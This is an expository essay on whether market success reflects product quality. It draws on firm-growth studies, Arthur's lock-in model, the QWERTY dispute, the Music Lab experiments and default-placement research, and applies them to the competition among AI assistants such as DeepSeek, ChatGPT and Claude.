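Later economists expressed the idea as a version of the replicator dynamics, in which firms more productive than their industry's average gain market share and less productive firms lose it. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested this in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, using data from about 1990 to 2004 on Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees. They measured productivity as value added per worker (roughly, sales minus the cost of materials and services, divided by staff) and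 growth as the change in sales. More productive firms grew faster in almost every industry, but they conclude that productivity typically explained less than 5% of the variance in growth, and profitability about 5%.

The figure for productivity may be too low. It is based on an index they call $S^2$ (unrelated to Godfrey-Smith's S), which is the share-of-variance formula given above and averages about 12% in each country. They get the lower figure by treating the index as a share of the variance that their statistical model explains, but the formula divides by the total variance. Even if the share is 12%, other causes account for most of the differences in growth.

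Productivity predicted profit much better, with an average index of 35% in Italy and 42% in France. Efficient firms seem to have taken their advantage mostly as higher margins rather than faster growth. A developer with a better model can likewise charge more for it, and a count of users would then understate the model's success.

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found a larger effect among 36,144 manufacturers in four countries. The earlier method compared each firm only with itself in other years, so it missed the effect of a firm always being more productive than its rivals. When these lasting differences were included, productivity explained 19% of the variance in growth in the median French industry, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain.

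Almost all of this came from changes in productivity. A firm whose productivity rose by 10% grew about 2 percentage points faster that year, while a steady lead over rivals added almost nothing to growth. This is hard to reconcile with the replicator dynamics, in which firms grow because they are ahead of their rivals. Sales growth may also partly explain the rise in measured productivity, because a large order raises a firm's sales and its value added per worker in the same year. Dosi and colleagues accept that their estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

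They also split each industry's productivity growth into two parts, which correspond roughly to the two terms of the Price equation. One part comes from productive firms employing a larger share of the industry's workers, and the other from firms becoming more productive themselves. The shift towards productive firms accounted for 10% of the growth in the median French industry, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany, and firms' own improvement accounted for the rest.

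Profit is no better as a measure of fitness. *Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'* (Coad, 2007) used data on 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. According to the abstract of an earlier version, firms with higher past profits later grew faster in sales and employment but more slowly in value added. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri describe the effect on growth as small. In their sample of American firms founded in 2004, profitability had a negligible effect on growth over the first eight years.

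There is more support for the idea that markets remove the least fit firms. Bellone, Musso and colleagues (2006), in *Productivity and Market Selection of French Manufacturing Firms in the Nineties*, found that selection favoured more productive firms but was harsher on new firms. The more productive of the young American firms were also more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the differences in survival.

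The link between productivity and growth may look weak partly because it is measured as a straight line. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) reports that growth in firms' fixed assets rises with productivity up to a point and then falls, much as adoption does in the example of the medium-sized models. A straight line fitted to that pattern would understate how much growth depends on productivity. But Dosi and colleagues looked for a curve in their data on sales and didn't find one.

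These results apply more naturally to AI developers than to model versions, since a released version can't improve as a firm can. They also concern one trait at a time. In the studies of established manufacturers, much of the variance comes from lasting but unidentified differences between firms. Some of these may be outside advantages, such as a protected local market, but others may be traits, such as a well-designed product or a manager who wants to expand. A low share for productivity therefore doesn't show that firms' traits as a whole matter little, and a low share for benchmark scores wouldn't show that AI models' traits matter little either.

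## Increasing returns and lock-in

If productivity explains only a small part of why some firms outgrow others, early success may explain some of the rest. Some products become more attractive as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. This can come from network effects, as with telephones, which are more useful when more people have one, or from makers improving a product as they learn from its use. A small early lead can then attract more users and grow, so the final outcome may depend on the order of early events, a pattern known as path dependence.

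The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model of lock-in through increasing returns. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can commit a market to a technology that may not be the best. The argument was so unorthodox that the paper went through 14 rewrites over six years, according to IIASA, the research institute that issued the first version.

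### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them are type 1 and prefer A, while the other half are type 2 and prefer B. The payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | $a_1 + r\,n_A$ | $b_1 + r\,n_B$ |
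| Type 2 | $a_2 + r\,n_A$ | $b_2 + r\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $r$ is the gain from each of them. (Arthur lets $r$ differ between the types.) The fixed terms are the adopters' own tastes, so $a_1 > b_1$ and $b_2 > a_2$. An observer knows everything except the order in which the two types arrive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the 1989 article, uses the phrase "historical small events" for whatever the observer doesn't know.

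Let $d = n_A - n_B$ be A's lead. A type 2 adopter gives up B for A when $a_2 + r\,n_A$ reaches $b_2 + r\,n_B$, and a type 1 adopter gives up A for B in the same way. The leads at which this happens are

$$L_A = \frac{b_2 - a_2}{r} \quad \text{for A}, \qquad L_B = \frac{a_1 - b_1}{r} \quad \text{for B}$$

Once A is ahead by $L_A$, both types choose A. In this state, called lock-in, every new arrival adds to A's lead and B never gains another adopter.

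Suppose each earlier adoption is worth 1 unit, type 1 adopters value A at 10 units more than B, and type 2 adopters value B at 5 units more than A. A is then locked in at a lead of 5 and B at a lead of 10, if we assume that people who are indifferent join the leader. Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. The average result of a fair game is zero, so if $p$ is the probability that A wins from an even start,

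$$5p - 10(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \frac{10}{15} = \frac{2}{3}$$

In general, $p = L_B/(L_A + L_B)$. By a standard result for such games, the contest lasts $L_A \times L_B$ adopters on average, or 50 here, so the millionth arrival almost certainly has no effect on the winner. A's chance of winning rises from 67% to 87% if the first three arrivals are all type 1, and falls to 47% if they are all type 2.

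A technology's merit affects its odds of winning. If A improves by 2 units for everyone, the two thresholds become 3 and 12, and A wins 80% of the time. If it improves by 5, type 2 adopters no longer prefer B, and A always wins. But as long as each technology has people who prefer it, the early arrivals decide which one takes the market. In the original example, B wins a third of the time, although adopters would be better off by an average of 2.5 units each if everyone had A.

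The strength of the increasing returns doesn't affect these odds, because $r$ cancels out of the formula for $p$. Halving $r$ doubles both thresholds, so the contest takes about 200 adopters instead of 50, and A still wins two times out of three.

Without increasing returns, the order of arrival soon stops mattering. If returns are constant ($r = 0$), market shares come to reflect what people prefer, because type 1 adopters always choose A and type 2 adopters always choose B. When both types are equally likely to arrive, each technology's share approaches 50%, and after 10,000 adopters it typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. If 70% of adopters were type 1, A's share would approach 70%.

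Diminishing returns ($r < 0$) keep the shares even closer together. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. When one technology gets too far ahead, its payoff falls so much that even the people who like it choose the other. The lead therefore stays within fixed limits and becomes negligible relative to the market as the market grows.

### The Pólya urn

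A simpler model of the same kind is named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from a half to two thirds, but by the time the urn holds a thousand balls, a draw changes the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle down, but luck determines where, and red's share is equally likely to settle at any level between 0 and 100%.

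This simple urn is path dependent but doesn't produce a monopoly. Its shares become steady, so steady market shares don't prove that customers have sorted products by merit. A colour takes over only if being ahead gives it a more than proportional advantage. If the chance of drawing a colour depended on the square of its number of balls, a colour with 60% of the balls would have a 69% chance of coming up next. Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski proved that in generalised urns of this sort, one colour's share approaches 100% with certainty when increasing returns are unbounded.

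### The case of the keyboard

The economic historian Paul David used the urn to explain why English-language keyboards begin with the letters QWERTY. According to his *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), a Milwaukee printer named Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. By the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival makers soon offered other layouts, some of them on machines that had no typebars to jam. One layout, called the Ideal, had a row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

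David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Three conditions then produced lock-in. The first was technical interrelatedness, since a typewriter is worth more to an office if typists know its layout. The second was economies of scale, because QWERTY became cheaper to use as more typists learned it and more offices bought it. The third was that typists' training was hard to reverse, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

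David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". His evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. The gain in speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and summarised their case in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy study, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout became 75% faster, while those given more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. A later investigator, Earle Strong, also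 reported that Dvorak, who was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, had run the experiment himself.

Strong did his own test in the 1950s for the US government's General Services Administration. Ten typists trained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day, and took more than 25 days to get back to their old QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who got extra practice on QWERTY.

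Strong's result shows that retraining wasn't worth the expense, but that fits David's account, in which retraining is expensive. Ergonomic studies are better evidence against David because they compare the layouts more directly, and they found differences of at most a few percentage points. QWERTY also won despite having fast rivals. In August 1888 Frank McGurrin, the champion typist on Remington's QWERTY machine, won a New York contest at 95.8 words a minute. That same month Thomas Osborne reportedly reached 126 in Toronto on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

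### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis also thought that economists were running several claims together. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates them:

- In first-degree path dependence, early events have lasting effects, but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives.
- In second-degree path dependence, the outcome turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when it mattered.
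- In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse, and people had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better one but didn't take it.

Only third-degree path dependence is an error that people could remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the weaker forms are common, but object that economists use them to make remediable errors seem common too. David was claiming third-degree path dependence for the keyboard, since people could and should make a switch that repays its cost in ten days.

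Liebowitz and Margolis consider such errors rare because anyone who knows of a better path can profit by leading others to it. In one of Arthur's examples, all adopters are of the same type. Technology A gives each of the first ten adopters a payoff of 10, and the payoff rises by 1 every ten adoptions. B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 every ten adoptions, so it catches up after thirty. If people look only at today's payoff, they all choose A and nobody adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if people know these payoffs, and everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, it is an equilibrium for all of them to choose B. That is true, but it is also an equilibrium for all of them to choose A, because nobody wants to be the only user of B, so even people who know which technology is better need some idea of what others will do.

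Whether an error was remediable matters much less for Godfrey-Smith's S. If two equally good AI models compete and early luck gives one of them the whole market, users lose nothing, so the path dependence is only first-degree. But S is as low as it can be, because the models' traits explain none of the difference in their success.

### The replies

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, rejects the three degrees, arguing that they sort outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to an outcome. A market is locked in when only an outside shock can move it, and it may be locked in to the best option available. He also argues that third-degree cases are scarce by definition, because if everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it, sensible people would soon make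 the change. Those costs can still be a real loss if a different early choice would have avoided them. The scarcity argument isn't entirely fair to Liebowitz and Margolis, whose definition also covers errors that people could have avoided in the past.

David declined to debate the evidence about the keyboard itself. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999), he wrote that the keyboard was only an illustration and that the arguments over it had become a distraction. He also thought the burden of proof should fall on critics who believed the market had chosen well, because economic theory gives no reason to expect an efficient result when there are network effects. Arthur likewise described the keyboard as a rallying point for the larger question of whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes. His comment is quoted in *In the Church of Path Dependence* (His Story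 Is Bunk, 2013), a blog post hostile to both men.

The same post quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who used Liebowitz and Margolis's scepticism against them. He argued that if nobody knows which keyboard is best after more than a century, the market has failed to produce information that people ought to have. But that information would matter little if the layouts differ by only a few percentage points.

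The two sides have been arguing partly about different questions, whether QWERTY is inferior and whether it won by luck. David's claim that the typewriter industry chose the wrong system rests on weak evidence, and Galbraith and Kay (2025) write in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that his article entrenched many people's misconceptions about the keyboard. But a good keyboard can also win by luck. Bozzo (2009) finds Liebowitz and Margolis persuasive about Dvorak's layout but points out that ending up with an acceptable keyboard doesn't refute path dependence.

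Some experimental evidence suggests that people can escape a bad start. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes a laboratory study of competing platforms by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan. In sixty rounds of competition, the subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a large head start. Millions of strangers may find it harder to switch platforms together than people in a laboratory do.

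### When the assumptions fail

Increasing returns cause lock-in only if the gain from other people's adoption grows large enough to outweigh individual tastes. If the gain in the worked example stopped growing at 4 units, it couldn't outweigh a preference of 5 or 10, so everyone would keep choosing their favourite and both technologies would survive. Even if AI assistants have network effects, these may be too weak to lock anyone in.

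Arthur's model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. An owner could pay adopters to create an early lead instead of relying on luck. In the worked example, the owner of A could pay each type 2 arrival just enough to choose A, starting at 5 units and falling to 1 as the lead grows. Even if the first five arrivals were all type 2, payments totaling 15 units would lock in A. The owner of B would need up to 55 units to do the same, because type 1 adopters prefer A more strongly than type 2 adopters prefer B.

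Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar argument about the example with a single type of adopter. If a hundred people will eventually adopt, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 units to attract them, and B's owner up to 2,090. (The figure for B seems to count ten too many adopters. The correct total is 1,750, which still exceeds A's.) Competition between owners can therefore favour the technology that creates more value, and so raise S. But this works only if the owners can raise money on similar terms. If A's owner has a fortune from another business, A can win whether or not it is better, and its advantage is then a systematic extrinsic factor.

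Video recorders are Liebowitz and Margolis's main example of an early lead that didn't last. Sony started selling its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival format, VHS, reached the United States in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time to Betamax's two, and was outselling Betamax within months. By 1983 Betamax's share of world sales had fallen to 12%. Prices and promotion were closely matched, so recording time is a plausible explanation for VHS's success. VHS also came early enough that the market may not yet have been locked in to Betamax.

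New products can end a lock-in even after that point. A type 2 adopter whose machine wears out will buy A again if everyone else has it, so having to choose again isn't enough to end the lock-in. If A leads by 1,000 adopters in the worked example, a newcomer that can't share A's network has to be about 1,000 units better. A compatible newcomer needs a much smaller advantage. Windows replaced DOS, an older operating system, partly because people could keep their hardware. A new model version behind an existing AI assistant inherits the assistant's users, so lock-in can protect the assistant even as its model versions are replaced. Sometimes a new technology removes the conditions that held the old system in place, as David says microwave transmission did for the regulated American telephone monopoly.

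Arthur's adopters also choose only one technology each. Someone who uses both, or multihomes, adds one to each side's count and leaves the lead unchanged. If half of all arrivals multihomed, regardless of type, lock-in would take about 100 adopters instead of 50, and each technology's odds of winning would stay the same. If everyone did, neither technology would ever be locked in. Multihoming also helps the loser survive after lock-in, because people can use A when they need what everyone else uses and keep B for the jobs it does better. But they still choose which one to open each time, so one product can be used far more than the other even when both have similar numbers of users.

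## Imitation and chance

People copy one another even when they gain nothing from using the same product. In Arthur's model, adopters join the leader because its size makes it more valuable to them, but a song sounds the same however many people have heard it. Someone faced with dozens of unknown songs may still start with the popular ones, because other people's choices are a quick hint about which are good. If the first few listeners happened to pick a mediocre song, that hint is misleading, and a little early luck can grow into a large difference in success.

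### One market, eight histories

The best way to find out whether a hit owes its success to luck would be to rerun history and see whether it became a hit again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by obscure bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free.

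A random fifth of the visitors, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds", in which visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world. The songs and the kinds of visitor were the same in all eight, so if a song did much better in one world than in another, its traits couldn't explain the difference.

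The experiment had two versions, with about 700 people in each world. The first showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

The measure of a song's quality was its share of downloads in the independent group. This reflects the visitors' tastes as well as the music, so it is really a measure of how much a song appeals to this audience when nobody can copy. If $m_i$ is song $i$'s share of downloads and $n$ is the number of songs, the inequality of success in a world is the Gini coefficient

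$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|m_i - m_j|$$

which is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets every download. A song's unpredictability is the average difference between its shares in two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}|m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

In the first version, each world had only about 17 downloads per song, so shares would have differed somewhat between worlds even without copying. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and measured how much the halves differed.

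In both versions, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and less predictable. Both effects were stronger when the page ranked songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts are so bad at predicting hits. If the same song can succeed in one world and not in another, even someone who knew everything about the song couldn't reliably predict whether it would succeed.

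### Do early mistakes last?

In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts inverted the rankings. After a start-up period, they gave the most downloaded song the position and download count of the least downloaded one, swapped the second song with the 47th, and so on. The false rankings led people to download the worse songs more often than they otherwise would have.

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), a reanalysis, finds that the deception wore off. The swap favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the worse song's advantage shrank as the experiment went on. The song that had originally been first restarted at the bottom of a long page. Even so, among the second half of visitors after the swap, it beat the song that had originally been last by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

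Van de Rijt also compared the first and second halves of the downloads in the original experiment. Averaged over the eight worlds, the rank correlation between a song's downloads and its quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the first version and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second. Without copying, the second-half correlations would have been about 0.79 and 0.75. He concludes that the correction was nearly complete, which seems right for the first version but optimistic for the second. In one world of the second version, the correlation fell, and a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in the other seven worlds.

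One reason for the early errors may be that people can't try everything. The median visitor listened to a single song. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors missed many of the best songs because they had no guidance, while later ones used popularity to choose what to try and then downloaded the songs they liked.

An inferior product holds on to a lucky lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Suppose it has a share $x$ of past choices but would get only $q$ if people chose independently. If people give a weight $c$ to other people's choices and $1-c$ to their own judgement, the chance that the next person picks it is

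$$P = cx + (1-c)q$$

Whenever $x$ is greater than $q$ and $c$ is less than 1, $P$ is less than $x$, so the lead shrinks. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose the product on their own, but 95% of the first customers happen to choose it. If later customers give equal weight to their own preferences and to earlier customers' choices, 55% of them choose it, and the share keeps falling.

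This correction can be very slow. The excess share, $x - q$, shrinks on average in proportion to $N^{-(1-c)}$, where $N$ is the total number of choices so far. To halve the excess, the total has to quadruple if $c = 0.5$ and grow about a thousandfold if $c = 0.9$. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a correction that slow would come after the better version had already been replaced.

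People don't usually seem to copy each other much. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, 37% of answers matched an obviously wrong one that everyone else in the room had given, but this fell to 9% if one other person answered correctly. Van de Rijt ran an experiment with seven pairs of options, including songs and wallpaper, and gave the less appealing option in each pair a false lead. The experiment ran longer than the earlier studies, and the more appealing option eventually won in every trial.

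But his argument applies only when people can see every option, not when limited shelf space or media attention hides the unpopular ones. App charts and news stories are closer to the second case, because people may never try a good assistant outside the top few.

### Luck handed out at random

Van de Rijt and others had earlier tested the effect of luck on real websites. They gave an early success to randomly chosen people and projects, and compared them with others that got no help. University College London's summary, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives these results:

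| Website | Early success | Later success | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation | Further donations | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions | A positive rating of a product review | A "very helpful" rating | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | An award for a productive editor | Another award | 40% | 31% |
| Change.org | Twelve signatures on a petition | Another signature | 66% | 52% |

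The researchers chose at random whom to help, so talent can't explain these gaps. But extra help made little further difference. Kickstarter projects that began with four donations from the researchers went on to attract about eight times as many donations as projects that began with none. They attracted only 1.9 times as many as projects that began with one, and that difference could be due to chance. Van de Rijt adds that the early donations didn't noticeably change how many projects reached their funding goals.

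A first success seems to help mainly by getting something noticed. If the same is true of AI models, a lucky mention should help an unknown developer far more than it would help OpenAI.

### Giants without merit

Copying can produce very unequal success even if no option is better than any other. *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change* (Hahn and Bentley, 2003) models the choice of baby names this way. In each round of the simulation, every new baby gets the name of a randomly chosen baby from the round before, except for a few who get a name nobody has used. Biologists call this model neutral and use it for genetic drift among equally good variants of a gene.

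The model fits the 1,000 most common American boys' and girls' names in each decade of the twentieth century very well. A few names approached 10% of births, while many were at or below 0.01%. The simulation that fit best added an average of one new name per round. Names also gained and lost popularity, as they do in the model. Mildred was the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s and had dropped out of the top 1,000 by the 1990s, when Ashley was first.

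The neutral model can produce a market much like the one for AI assistants. With one new name per round, the standard formula from population genetics implies that at any moment about three names will each have more than a tenth of the population, and most of it together. In Sensor Tower's figures for May 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each had more than a tenth of assistant users, and 84% together. A market with a few large products and many small ones is therefore no evidence of selection, although the resemblance doesn't show that people choose assistants at random.

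They are not evidence of drift either. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of this research, describes the objection that several other processes can produce the same distribution. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found in *You Name It* that the popularity of names changes in a mostly regular way, more like the spread of an infection than like random copying. Names also tend to fall out of fashion about as fast as they came in, which there is no reason to expect from a process with no memory. This doesn't mean the best names win, because a name can spread predictably without being better than the others.

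### When fitness changes growth

Growth rates are more informative than market shares. Under neutral copying, every product has the same expected percentage growth, whatever its size, so a product that gets twice as many users by luck is expected to stay twice as large. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* makes this point about careers. After one of two equally able people has a lucky success, each person's expected future success is proportional to their past success, so the gap between them may look like a lasting difference in ability.

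The physicists Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, added differences in fitness to a model of this kind. New members join a network one at a time, as new pages join the web, and link to existing members. The chance that a newcomer links to member $i$ is

$$\Pi_i = \frac{\eta_i k_i}{\sum_j \eta_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of links $i$ already has and $\eta_i$ is its fitness, which never changes. If all fitnesses are equal, the oldest members have the most links. If they differ, a member that joined at time $t_i$ has links in proportion to $(t/t_i)^{\eta_i/C}$ at time $t$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on how fitness varies across the network. Fitter members therefore grow faster and can overtake older ones.

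How long a newcomer takes to catch up depends heavily on the size of its advantage. Suppose a page joins when the web is ten times as large as it was when an older rival joined. If the new page is 50% fitter, it catches up once the web is 1,000 times as large as when the rival joined. If it is only 10% fitter, it catches up once the web is 100 billion times as large. An early start can thus protect a product almost indefinitely from slightly better competitors, but not from much better ones.

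A companion paper by Bianconi and Barabási, *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, shows that the fittest member's share of all links usually shrinks towards zero as the network grows. But if members close to the maximum fitness are rare enough, the fittest one keeps a fixed share however many others join. They suggest Microsoft's long dominance in operating systems as a possible example.

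Fitness in this model includes more than merit. Bianconi and Barabási count a company's marketing as part of its fitness, along with the quality of its products. Researchers also often estimate fitness from growth. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) describes fitness as an empirical measure of how readily something attracts links, and reports that the fitness of scientific papers, measured by their citations, varies widely between papers but stays constant over time for each one. A paper from a famous laboratory could have high, constant fitness because of the laboratory's name. By this measure, an assistant preinstalled on every phone would also be very fit, although Godfrey-Smith's S would be low.

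### DeepSeek in January 2025

In late January 2025, Chinese developer DeepSeek's assistant overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American App Store, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Economy Middle East reported that the assistant had ranked 31st a couple of days earlier and that more than 80% of its downloads had come within the previous week.

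DeepSeek's growth began before most of the publicity. TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long* cites estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb that daily visits rose from 88,200 on November 9 to 336,800 on Christmas Day, a million on December 29 and 8.2 million on January 25, when DeepSeek passed Gemini. DeepSeek had released its V3 model on December 26 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, on January 20. This timing suggests that the new models' traits played a large part, although each release also attracted news coverage.

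Publicity then brought the app many more downloads. DeepSeek had reportedly trained its models on less advanced chips at a fraction of the usual cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by as much as 17% on January 27, according to Tech Edition's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT as the No. 1 app on the App*. The fall came too late to explain the app's growth up to January 25, but it drew the attention of people who don't follow AI. Sensor Tower (2025) counted more than 23 million downloads in the app's first 19 days, over twice as many as ChatGPT's app had in its first 19 days.

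A low training cost is newsworthy but doesn't make a chatbot more useful. A low price does help users, and 14% of positive DeepSeek reviews mentioned leaving ChatGPT to save money, according to Appfigures' *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China’s ChatGPT Rival* (2025). But price is only partly a trait of the model. Censorship and privacy came up in 37% of negative reviews. Censorship can be in a model's weights, but the privacy worries were about DeepSeek's servers in China, which are not part of the model.

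The role of chance is hard to measure. Investors' alarm and the stock market fall gave DeepSeek worldwide attention that it couldn't arrange again for its next release, so their effect is closer to chance than to a systematic advantage.

How much of the gain lasted depends on the measure. Windows Central (2025) reported that DeepSeek had fallen to number 51 in the American App Store by late February. But app charts mostly reflect new downloads, which can fall sharply while existing users stay. In China, average monthly downloads fell by 72% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but monthly users fell by only 9%, to 170 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in Tech Edition (2025).

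Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate Just Six Months* cites a gloomier estimate from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek's usage rate fell from 7.2% to about 3% over roughly the same period. The two estimates may be compatible, because a product's share can fall in a growing market even if it keeps most of its users. DeepSeek was also among the top three assistant apps by time spent in early 2026, which suggests that many users stayed.

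DeepSeek has kept its users in China partly because ChatGPT, its most famous rival, is unavailable there, and not purely because of its quality. China was the largest source of DeepSeek's traffic in January 2025, at 21%, according to a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*.

### From ChatGPT to Claude

The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026 started with a political dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. According to an opinion piece by Andrews (2026), *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?*, Claude then rose to the top of the App Store's free chart, and Anthropic reported record daily sign-ups.

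Andrews argues that trust, rather than a new feature, caused the change. Its speed supports this, because the companies' reputations shifted within hours while the models' weights stayed roughly the same.

Traits still mattered indirectly. People could leave ChatGPT in protest without giving up much because Claude could do most of the same work. Andrews calls performance "table stakes", meaning that an assistant needs it to compete but doesn't win by it. When rival models are this similar, something other than the model itself, such as a defence contract, can decide which one people use.

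Anthropic's refusal was a deliberate policy that could help Claude again in similar disputes, which would make it a systematic factor. OpenAI's announcement within hours was closer to luck, and it turned a story about one company into a direct comparison between two. Imitation probably added to the effect, since people posted instructions for switching and Claude's position at the top of the chart made it more visible. Andrews accepts that part of the movement followed a trend.

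The size of the effect is uncertain because the available figures cover periods that began before the dispute. Andrews reports that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that its paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026. ChatGPT's web traffic had also fallen before the dispute, dropping by 5.59% in December 2025 while Gemini's rose by 28.38%, according to Fortune (2026). ChatGPT's traffic recovered somewhat in January.

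Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites was still much larger in October than a year earlier. But the overall share doesn't show whether the people who arrived in March stayed. Many of them may have tried Claude in protest because of the publicity, then kept using it because they liked the model's traits. Or they may have returned to ChatGPT while newer versions of Claude attracted other people.

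## Default placement and bundling

The people who moved to Claude in early 2026 had to look for it and install it. Many people never go to that trouble, because an assistant already comes with their phone, browser or office software. Companies can arrange this in several ways:

- A default is the product that handles a request unless the user changes a setting, such as the search engine that answers whatever someone types into a browser's address bar.
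- Preinstallation puts a product on a device before anyone buys it, but the owner still has to open it.
- Bundling means supplying one product together with another, as Microsoft does when it adds Copilot to Windows.
- Exclusive distribution is a contract that stops a phone maker or other partner from carrying rival products.

A default receives requests without any decision by the user, while preinstallation only saves the user a download. Evidence about one is therefore at best a rough guide to the other.

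### How a default keeps its users

Changing a default takes some effort, which economists call a switching cost. People may also never think about the setting, however easy it is to change. And if they have never tried a rival, they may underestimate it and keep the default even if someone makes them choose.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, combine these three explanations in a model of the choice between Google and Bing. In simplified notation, the share of people who use the search engine that isn't their default is

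$$s = (1-\varphi)\,F(q-k)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, $k$ is the switching cost, and $q$ is how much better people think the other engine is (negative if they think it is worse). $F(x)$ is the fraction of attentive people who would choose the other engine if its advantage were $x$. Tastes vary, so some people choose the other engine even when most think it is worse.

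Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of people never reconsider their default search engine, that switching costs are close to zero, and that about 18% of Chrome users would choose Bing if they knew it well. If all users were this well informed and Google were the default, Bing's share would be 66% of 18%, or about 12%. If Bing were the default, it would also keep the 34% who never reconsider, giving it 46%. Changing the default would therefore nearly quadruple Bing's share without changing the search engine or anyone's opinion of it. Most Chrome users actually know little about Bing, and its share among them is about 1%.

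### Paying people to use Bing

These estimates come from an experiment in spring 2024. The researchers recruited 2,354 Americans who used desktop or laptop computers, through an online survey panel called Prolific. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 of them met all the conditions for the final analysis, which included keeping the extension for two months. About 96% did most of their searches on Google. The researchers assigned these Google users to groups at random:

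| Group | People analysed | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Instructions about browser bookmarks |
| Active choice | 149 | Had to choose a default search engine, with help in setting it |
| Default change | 136 | An offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later reminder to switch back |
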